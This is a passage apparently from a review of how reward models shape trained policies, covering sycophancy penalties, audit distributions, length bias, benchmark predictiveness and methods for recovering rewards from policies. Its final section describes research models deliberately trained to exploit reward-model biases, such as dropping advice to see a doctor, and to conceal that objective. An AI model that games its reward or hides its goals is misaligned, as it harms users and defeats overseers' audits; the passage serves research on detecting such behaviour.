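The formula also indicates how to stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues consider every policy that agrees with a false claim no more often than the reference policy does. Among these, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and a developer can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every response that agrees with the false claim:

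$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example where agreement scores 1 and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is also 1, which cancels the preference and keeps agreement at 30%. The formula doesn't include the starting rate, so the 1% policy needs the same penalty.

The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing response by the same amount, so it doesn't change how training ranks agreeing responses against each other, or corrections against each other. It also stays exact under strong optimisation, because it is calculated from the exponentiated scores. In the example with grovelling comments, no penalty seems necessary at $\beta = 1$ judging by the mean scores, but the formula gives 0.40.

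Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false claims. This penalty prevents agreement from increasing on average, although agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The developer would need to know which claims are false and which responses agree with them. Fein and colleagues' failed attempt to remove only harmful agreement suggests that a reward model's activations may not reliably show which claims are false. A detector for agreement would make mistakes, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing. The penalty also does not reduce existing sycophancy, so a policy that agrees with a false claim half the time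 after SFT will still do so after the corrected training.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's earlier experiment as support, but the penalty in that experiment applied to comments on poems, where the user's opinion was neither true nor false.

### What the ideal calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to agree on prompts where it already agreed 30% of the time may make it agree more on prompts where it agreed 1% of the time. The actual rate could therefore be higher than the 2.7% in the example. Training can also stop well short of the optimum, in which case the policy changes less than the formula predicts.

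The formula also uses a fixed reward. Developers may instead collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and use the trained policy as the next reference policy. Even if the reward stayed the same, a second round at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement from 54% to 76%, the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.5$. A new reward model could increase or reverse the effect.

The formula also covers only one response at a time and treats any earlier conversation in the prompt as given. When a policy agrees that the café will be profitable, the owner may write her next message more confidently, which could make further agreement more likely. The formula can describe each response, but it doesn't predict how the conversation develops.

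### Where a reward model needs to be accurate

Because the scores are exponentiated, a reward model that misjudges very few responses can still produce a policy that usually writes bad ones. Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of the reference policy's responses correctly and scores the remaining 0.1%, which have some hidden flaw, ten points too high. If all the responses would otherwise score the same, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ will write flawed responses 96% of the time. The error would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy on the reference policy's responses.

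*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in a simplified mathematical setting, where a list of random numbers $x$ represents a prompt and response together. The true reward $r^*(x)$ depends only on the position of $x$ along one hidden direction (hence "single-index model"), and a curve with an upper limit turns that position into a reward. A small neural network must learn first the direction and then the curve from examples with noisy rewards $y$.

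They judge the network by how much true reward its policy earns. For that purpose, the errors that matter are those on responses the policy is likely to write, so the ideal measure of the learned reward $\hat r$ gives more weight to responses with a high true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big[e^{\,r^*(x)/\beta}\,\big(y-\hat r(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The best value of $\beta$ in this weighting differs between the two stages. While the network is still finding the direction, a very small $\beta$ concentrates learning on a few high-reward examples that may be misleading. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a moderate $\beta$ is enough for a constant fraction of the network's neurons to find the direction, and that the required value does not grow with the number of dimensions. Once the network has found the direction, the second stage can use a smaller $\beta$.

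A smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the highest true rewards but makes errors in the learned reward more harmful. For a curve with an ordinary rounded peak, one term in the error bound is proportional to $\beta^{-1.375}\,T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of examples used to fit the curve. Halving $\beta$ would then require about 45 times as many examples to keep that term constant. This is an upper bound in an idealised setting, so the actual increase could be much smaller, and another factor in the bound also depends on $\beta$. Still, the bound illustrates why a developer with limited data may get a better policy from weaker optimisation (a larger $\beta$).

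Nobody knows the true reward, so a developer might base the weights on an earlier, imperfect reward model. If that model gives very high scores to a narrow group of responses, the new model uses most of its data on that group and learns less about the rest. Higuchi and colleagues identify this as one statistical mechanism behind reward overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

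The analysis is entirely theoretical, with no human comparisons or language model. But it suggests that an examiner should look for a preference for approval over benefit among the comments a well-trained policy is likely to write. If a reward model for the café comments misjudges the rambling ones, this matters little, since such a policy will seldom write them. The reward model does have to distinguish a polished, encouraging comment that mentions the rent from an equally polished one that doesn't, and measuring reliance mainly on mediocre comments may not show whether it can.

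## Why examining the reward model may not predict the policy

An examiner measures how much a reward model relies on a feature by using prompts and responses that she has chosen or collected. Researchers call this set the audit distribution. During training, the reward model scores responses that the policy generates, which change as the policy learns. The trained policy's responses make up the policy-induced distribution. The reward model can rely on a feature in one distribution but not the other, so an examiner can audit the reward model correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour for the policy.

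### One reward model, two sets of responses

Suppose a reward model adds a point for every 100 words in a response, up to 300 words, and subtracts a point for every 100 words beyond that. An examiner who tests responses of 50 to 250 words will conclude that the model rewards length. A policy trained on it will write responses of around 300 words, and a second examiner who lengthens those will see their scores fall. Each examiner's finding is correct for the range of lengths they tested.

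Lamparth and colleagues measure reliance in a way that makes this explicit. They collect the features they are tracking, such as length and stated confidence, into a vector $\Phi$, and find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the score:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\, r].$$

Each entry of $g$ is the coefficient of one feature, as in an ordinary regression. Both expectations are averages over the audit responses, so a different set of responses will usually give different coefficients.

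To remove the reward model's reliance on feature $i$, a developer can subtract the feature's term and train on $r - g_i\phi_i$. The feature's coefficient on the audit responses is then zero by construction, so checking the correction on those same responses does not test whether it works.

In one simulation, the reward model's score includes the square of a feature, so the feature's effect depends on how much of it a response already has. The feature's coefficient was 1.0 on one audit set and −1.4 on another, where the feature's average was 1.5 standard deviations lower. A correction based on the first set lowered the trained policy's true reward by 0.10, and one based on the second set raised it by 0.14. The reward model, the reference policy and $\beta$ were the same both times.

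### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the scores of several responses to each prompt. The reward model was Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, and they subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At $\lambda = 8$, a response gains about 2.7 points for being 34 tokens shorter.

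| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, so it had probably not forgotten the facts. Sycophancy did not change significantly either. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one bias pushes training toward another feature correlated with it.

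Confidence and accuracy did not change in the runs trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than training on the reward model in general.

Those same runs complicate predicting a policy from an audit. In Fein and colleagues' tests, this reward model almost always preferred a plain answer to a hedged one, even when the answer was wrong. An examiner who knew that would probably have expected training to make the policy more confident, but without the penalty it didn't. The two measures differ, since the tests concerned an opening phrase and the runs concerned a stated level of confidence, on which this reward model was somewhat better calibrated. Still, the strong preference found in the audit did not visibly affect the policy until the developers added the penalty.

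Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence by saying that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges take up words, and that reward models score confident answers higher anyway. It's also possible that the reward model had little to do with it, since a policy trained to be brief has less room for doubts, or for working that might have led it to the right answer. Training another policy with the same length penalty, but with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence, would help to separate the two explanations. The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may be quite different for others.

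### Four policies that look the same in an audit

A correction can improve the policy or make it worse, and either way it may also change another unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues use a small example to prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always tell these outcomes apart.

Suppose responses differ in length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Only quality benefits the user, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. A developer notices the problem with length and removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus quality.

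If the three features follow a normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward gives them weights $c$, then the ideal policy's averages are $\Sigma c/\beta$. The correction changes the weights from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$. The averages for length, confidence and quality therefore change by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\big(1,\ \rho_{\text{LC}},\ \rho_{\text{LQ}}\big),$$

where $\rho_{\text{LC}}$ is the correlation of length with confidence in the reference policy's responses and $\rho_{\text{LQ}}$ is its correlation with quality. With $\beta = 1$, length always falls by one standard deviation. The rest depends on the reference policy.

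| Reference policy | $\rho_{\text{LC}}$ | $\rho_{\text{LQ}}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but so does overconfidence |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence replaces length, and quality falls |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

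Discouraging length improves Policy A's weaker answers, which are padded, but the same correction makes Policy D worse because its long answers contain useful information.

Now suppose the examiner tests the correction on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. She gets identical results for all four policies, because the reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same each time. Knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help her, and neither would a larger benchmark or a different statistic, as long as she uses the same responses for every policy.

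(In the published proof, length and confidence have a positive correlation, so confidence falls when length does. The definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, which seems too strict, since a policy that had been overconfident would be better for becoming less so.)

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also requires the audit responses to differ from the reference policy's. An examiner who audits the reference policy's responses and knows $\beta$ can use the covariance formula to estimate what the trained policy will do, unless training favours responses too rare to appear in the sample.

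According to a second, more encouraging theorem, the examiner can always tell which outcome occurred if she measures the policies trained with and without the correction and records the change in true reward and in every unwanted feature. This is nearly true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes, but it is useful because it shows what developers need to report. The measurements are still hard, because someone has to judge the true quality of open-ended advice. The guarantee also covers only the features she thought to track.

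### What developers of corrections have reported

Lamparth and colleagues looked for these measurements in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects. In five, including two that the team re-tested, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured the trained policy or the selected responses and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to the other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward.

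Even so, most of the corrections may well have worked, and the twelve with improvements are some evidence of that. Liu and colleagues also came fairly close to what the survey asks for when they tested their edited reward models, since they compared the length, sycophancy and quality of responses from policies trained with and without the edits.

A correction to a reward model can appear to work in an audit and still have unexpected effects. In 2025, Huang and colleagues published a method that estimates how a reward model's score varies with response length and subtracts that trend. In a re-test on five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to different AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, the four newer models all penalised length after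 the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalised it before. On grade-school maths problems, all five models favoured length after the correction.

A policy chooses only between responses to a given prompt, so training depends on how the reward model scores responses to the same prompt. If hard questions get long answers and high scores, but the shorter answer to any single question scores higher, pooling answers across questions could completely hide the reward model's preference for short ones.

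The researchers then used best-of-N to see what the corrections did to the selected responses. The results were mixed. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected reward model's in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy in maths dropped by 3.6 percentage points in one case. They also re-tested Fein and colleagues' null-space projection, which held up better and improved results for four of the five reward models. (Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers.)

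### Shorter responses that side with the user

A length correction is most likely to affect features that vary with length, and sycophancy may be one of them. Lamparth and colleagues selected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only those where other users had decided the poster was. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to these posts. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, the responses that an AI judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others.

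That difference is only about twenty words, but its direction is surprising, because shortening responses might be expected to remove flattery. In these conversations, telling someone that he behaved badly may take more words because the response has to explain why. A developer who penalised length could then end up favouring responses that take the user's side.

There is no direct evidence that this happens in training. The length penalty in the GRPO experiment did not significantly change sycophancy, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policies trained on the edited reward models became less sycophantic. When the researchers asked the eight models for a simple verdict on each post, the verdict was not reliably related to length either. The link seems to depend on the kind of response, so there is good reason to measure it on the policy in question.

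### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Corrections are a special case, and developers more often want to know whether a reward model that does well on a benchmark will also train a good policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this for their own benchmark in *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to select better responses in best-of-N sampling, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tülu 3 8B after SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the response it scored highest. The benchmark's own responses came from 20 other models and some human writers, so its scores were still predictive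 when a different model wrote the responses.

The results for PPO were different. The researchers trained the same Tülu model with 17 of the reward models and averaged its scores over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, provided that they had similar origins to the policy. A poor benchmark score was a warning sign, but once the score was decent, a higher one improved the policy little.

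Reward models with different origins did much worse. Some started from Llama Instruct, a relative of the Tülu model with different post-training, and others had learned from comparisons on different prompts than PPO used. Several of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. Runs with a smaller $\beta$ showed the same pattern, and other benchmarks had the same weakness.

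Lamparth and colleagues cite this as consistent with their theorem. The match is loose, because the theorem keeps the reward model fixed and varies the reference policy, whereas Malik and colleagues did the opposite. It isn't clear why origins matter so much, but a reward model may score text more reliably when the text resembles what its own base model would generate. Drawing on work by Razin and colleagues, Malik and colleagues also point to how much the scores vary between the policy's responses to a single prompt. If a reward model gives all of them nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, however accurate the reward model is on a benchmark.

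An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024), had pointed the same way when it compared reward models in PPO. Malik and colleagues describe the finding as similar performance from reward models with quite different benchmark accuracy, while Lamparth and colleagues stress that the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy. Both descriptions can be true, because if all the policies were about equally good, their exact order may not mean much.

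This evidence is about how good a policy becomes at various tasks. It doesn't directly show whether a preference for agreement carries over from the reward model to the policy, since a reward model could train a weak policy and still make it more inclined to agree. But it is a reason to distrust predictions for a policy whose origins differ from the reward model's.

### When policies did follow the reward model

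Some of the reward model's preferences do carry over to the policy, and length is the best-documented one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. No improvement within a group could be due to much longer responses.

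They also ran PPO with no reward model at all. In its place they used a formula that depends only on a response's length and a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{n(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

AI judges then compared the trained policies' responses with those of the starting model.

| Source of comparisons | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left within length groups | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
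|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to general questions (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Pairs generated by an AI system (RLCD) | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Almost all of the WebGPT policy's gain in reward came from longer answers. The reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, so an examiner who measured this would have correctly predicted the effect of training. The same thing still happens to a lesser degree, for example in the Qwen policy that Liu and colleagues trained on an unedited reward model.

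The win rates for the length formula are harder to interpret because AI judges may favor long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. But on the WebGPT questions, the policy trained on the formula won 56% of the time with answers averaging only 118 tokens. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. So training on a reward for length alone had also changed something else about the answers, and the judges favored that change.

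Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the answers improved. Repetitive filler would take the policy far from the starting model, so adding description may have been the way to write more with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty the win rate fell to 53%, which is consistent with this explanation. Anyone could read the reward's formula, but an examiner could not have predicted the improvement from it without also knowing how the starting model tends to write in longer answers.

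Removing the preference for length was difficult. Changes to PPO, such as a higher KL coefficient or a length penalty, either left responses longer than the starting model's or stopped training from working. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation with length, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing the RLCD data only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

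### Measurements to make on the policy

Suppose an examiner finds that a reward model favours agreement with mistaken users, and that the policy trained on it also agrees with them. To conclude that the reward model caused this behaviour, she needs to know how often the policy agreed on the same prompts before training. If it agreed just as often then, the reward model may have had no effect on this behaviour.

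If agreement did rise, she needs to compare the policy with a second one that differs only in the suspected cause. She can train again with the same settings, adding Shapira and colleagues' penalty for endorsing a false claim on prompts where she knows the answer. If agreement rises just as much, something else is responsible, such as a general preference for encouraging language. She should repeat both runs with several random seeds, because runs with identical settings can differ. In the GRPO experiment, the runs without a length penalty provided the comparison. Without them, it would have been easy to blame the reward model for the policy's overconfidence.

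She should also measure the reward model's reliance on agreement again, using counterfactual pairs built from the trained policy's responses. This would show whether the reward model still favours agreement in the kind of text the policy now writes.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the policy's responses for any correction. For the question of approval and benefit, correctness can't be measured by another rating given before the outcome is known, for the reason Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment showed. Answer keys would work for factual questions, and raters who know the outcome would work for advice.

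A correction can also change the scale of the scores, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. The examiner should report the scale before and after the correction, or rescale the scores to keep it the same. Otherwise, a policy may agree less often only because training changed it less in every respect.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying the correction at partial strength if the policy gets worse. If the policy improves at half strength, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature was probably carrying useful information. Length does this when a comment on the café plan is long because it works out the rent.

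Finally, they advise testing with at least two reference policies of different origins, since the same correction can help one and harm another. They accept best-of-N as an alternative that takes less compute than training. It's a sensible first check because it uses the policy's own responses. But Malik and colleagues found reward models that chose well among a policy's responses and then failed to improve the same policy in PPO, so anyone making a claim about a trained policy will usually have to train one.

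## Inferring the reward from the policy when the reward model is not available

Developers of the leading AI assistants seldom publish their reward models, so an outside examiner usually has only the policy. She can still try to work backwards, using the same rearrangement of the ideal-policy formula with which Christian and colleagues compared base models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

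The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when she compares two of them. In the earlier business-plan example, training with $\beta = 1$ raised praise from 30% to 54% and lowered criticism from 70% to 46%. The log ratio is about 0.58 for praise and −0.42 for criticism. These differ by one point, which is how much higher the reward model scored praise than criticism.

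This calculation needs the reference policy, which developers of closed assistants rarely release either. It also assumes that training came close to the optimum. If the developer trained on several rewards between the two models, the log ratio shows only their combined effect.

### Recovering a known toxicity reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers used it in robotics long before they applied it to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested it on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with PPO to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

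For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model, $o^+$, with a toxic output from the original model, $o^-$. The recovered reward $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of the original model's activations. With $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$, they chose the weights to minimise

$$L(x) = \max(-x,\,-2x).$$

The second term is the larger one when $x$ is negative, so a pair ranked the wrong way round counts double.

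The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the original reward in both cases. These figures measure agreement with people's labels, not with the reward used in training. A faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so the higher accuracy does not show that the original reward was recovered.

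The results for the larger model are another reason for doubt. PPO lowered its probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts only from 23.7% to 22.2%, compared with a fall from 12.4% to 6.7% in the smaller model. Yet the reward recovered from the larger model was more accurate, even though there was less change in behaviour to learn from. The sorting of the pairs may explain this. If every pair contrasts toxic with non-toxic text, a method can learn to recognise toxicity with little information from the policy's training.

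An examiner interested in approval and benefit can't sort the outputs this way without assuming the answer. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that capture the property of interest when studying an unknown model, but this also requires knowing what to look for.

They then used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. The probability of toxic output fell to 6.2% in the smaller model and 22.3% in the larger one, much as it had with the original reward. So a recovered reward can work for training even if it isn't the one the developer used.

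The experiment also showed that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Sixty passes through the data produced 60 versions of the smaller model's reward, and eight classified text about equally well. Some mainly gave low scores to toxic text, while others mainly gave high scores to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for an examiner who wants to know which reward the developer actually used.

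### Narrowing the choice

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers tried to reduce this ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They identified these "failures" using either the recovered reward's scores or toxicity labels.

They also measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards directly. They shifted and rescaled each set of scores to have an average of zero and absolute values that sum to one, then added up the absolute differences between the two sets. The distance ranges from zero, for a perfect match, to two. The table gives their results for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using one of their two training objectives.

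| Method | Classifying toxicity (AUC, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight on failures | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from the recovered scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The best classifier is the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. The version that is actually closest needs toxicity labels, which an examiner would have no reason to collect without knowing that the reward concerned toxicity.

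Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer rewards that fit the data. But a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward, which an overly strict requirement can exclude.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) represents the ambiguity as a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to more pairs of outputs. The average recovered reward identified the trained model's output in about 75 to 77% of pairs when the true reward was low toxicity, and in about 73% when it came from a model of helpfulness.

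When the researchers inserted irrelevant words into prompts, the remaining uncertainty about the reward was unusually high for the affected outputs. This uncertainty distinguished them from ordinary outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

They also trained policies on the recovered rewards. The policy trained on the reward from the first fifth of the data avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from more data wrote coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward.

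A narrow distribution can still be wrong, because every candidate in it is a weighted sum of the same fixed features. If the true reward has a different form, more data will narrow the distribution around the best of the wrong candidates. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted-sum form is restrictive for complex behaviour.

### Recovering five reward models

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the examiner's problem. They trained Llama 2 7B against five known reward models and tried to recover each one from samples of the trained policy's responses. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained policy with four from the reference policy, and trained a network to pick out the trained policy's response.

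If the policy is ideal, the probability that candidate $i$ is the trained policy's response is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\,r(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

This follows because the odds that a response came from the trained policy are proportional to $\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $Z(x)$ cancels. A network that does the task perfectly must therefore have learned $r/\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. The examiner needs samples from both models but not their probabilities. With one response from each model, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

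The published derivation omits $\beta$ at one step, which hides a limit on what this method can recover. Rescaling the scores has the same effect on a policy as changing $\beta$, so the two can't be distinguished from samples, however many there are. This doesn't matter for predicting the policy's behaviour, which depends only on the ratio of the scores to $\beta$.

The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true scores and ranked the same response higher in 84 to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose the new policies' responses over those of the original policies 46 to 49% of the time, so it rated the two about equally.

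These results are good, but they are averages. A reward model's preference for agreeing with mistaken users affects only some prompts, and those prompts could be among the 12 to 16% of pairs where the two rewards disagree. The experiment did not check this. A researcher could test it by training a policy on a reward model whose regressive agreement is already known, recovering the reward from the policy, and measuring regressive agreement in the recovered reward.

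Beigi and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break the recovered reward into internal features. In a test with a reward model biased toward length, they flagged 22 features, whose GPT-4o labels fell under elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. But flagging a feature required roughly 100 to 500 responses already known to exploit the reward. To find a reward for flattery this way, an examiner would first have to collect flattering responses that had scored too highly.

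### Weighing candour against kindness

An examiner who has no reference policy can still estimate how much weight a few considerations, chosen in advance, have in a model's choices. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) does this for three considerations. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed assistants.

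The task comes from a psychology study of politeness. Someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The method assumes that the probability of choosing phrase $u$ when the true opinion is $s$ is

$$P(u\mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}}\,]\big).$$

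$U_{\mathrm{inf}}$ is high if the listener can work out the true opinion from the phrase. $U_{\mathrm{soc}}$ is high if the phrase suggests a good opinion, whatever the truth. $U_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is high if the phrase makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between candour and kindness. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how consistently the model chooses the phrase with the highest total.

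The first two terms are fairly close to benefit and user approval. To see what affects them, Murthy and colleagues trained eight open models, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Training on HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, generally gave more weight to the social term than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset aimed at instruction following and truthfulness. However, the difference between models built on Qwen and Llama lasted throughout training and seemed to matter more.

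An examiner who applied this method only to a finished assistant could therefore mistake something inherited from the base model for an effect of the reward. To tell the two apart, she would need to compare estimates from before and after training, which requires access to the earlier model. The method also returns three weights for any policy, even one whose choices depend entirely on other factors. Murthy and colleagues accept that the goals these weights represent may not be the ones that best describe language models.

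### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes part of this inference unnecessary. It starts from the same rearranged formula, but uses the log ratio in place of a reward model's score when fitting raters' choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

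Both scores include $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. This makes the method practical, because calculating $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response. Training then adjusts the policy until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

The log ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is called the implicit reward. To infer the reward from a policy trained with PPO, an examiner has to assume that training came close to the optimum. She doesn't need this assumption with DPO, because a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, even if training stopped early.

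Anyone with the weights of both the policy and the reference model can calculate the implicit reward of any response, even one the policy would almost never write. An examiner can therefore test a DPO model with counterfactual pairs, as she would a reward model. For example, she could write two comments on the café plan that differ only in whether they agree with the owner, and compare their implicit rewards. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, she could also see which words account for the difference.

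*Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends this approach to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses without comparisons. Under its assumptions, the log-probability of each token equals a reward plus a term that cancels out over the whole response. However, a reward inferred this way reflects what the example writers tended to produce, which may not be what a rater would have approved of.

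Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the implicit reward generalizes less well to new comparisons than conventional reward models do. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this weakness to the implicit reward relying more on superficial cues in a response's particular tokens.

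The implicit reward can therefore describe the policy well even though it is a poor substitute for asking the raters. If DPO taught a model to favour certain words by accident, the implicit reward will favour them too, because it measures how training changed the policy's probabilities. In the OLMo 3 case, DPO increased sycophancy although researchers found no apparent preference for it in the comparisons. An examiner would probably find that the implicit reward favours agreement there, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that the raters had liked agreement.

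### A policy trained to exploit reward models

A third candidate target, besides approval and benefit, is the reward model's own score. In an experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) trained a model to do whatever reward models favour and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three of them found the objective.

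In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the result. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that suggests seeing a doctor. They then used DPO to teach the model to exploit most of these biases, holding out five.

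These biases distinguish the three candidates. Adding chocolate to onion soup is unlikely to please the user or a rater, and leaving out advice to see a doctor could do serious harm. A policy that does both because it has learned that reward models favour them is following the score even where it conflicts with approval and benefit.

DPO also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter had missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and that the model learned to copy the omission.

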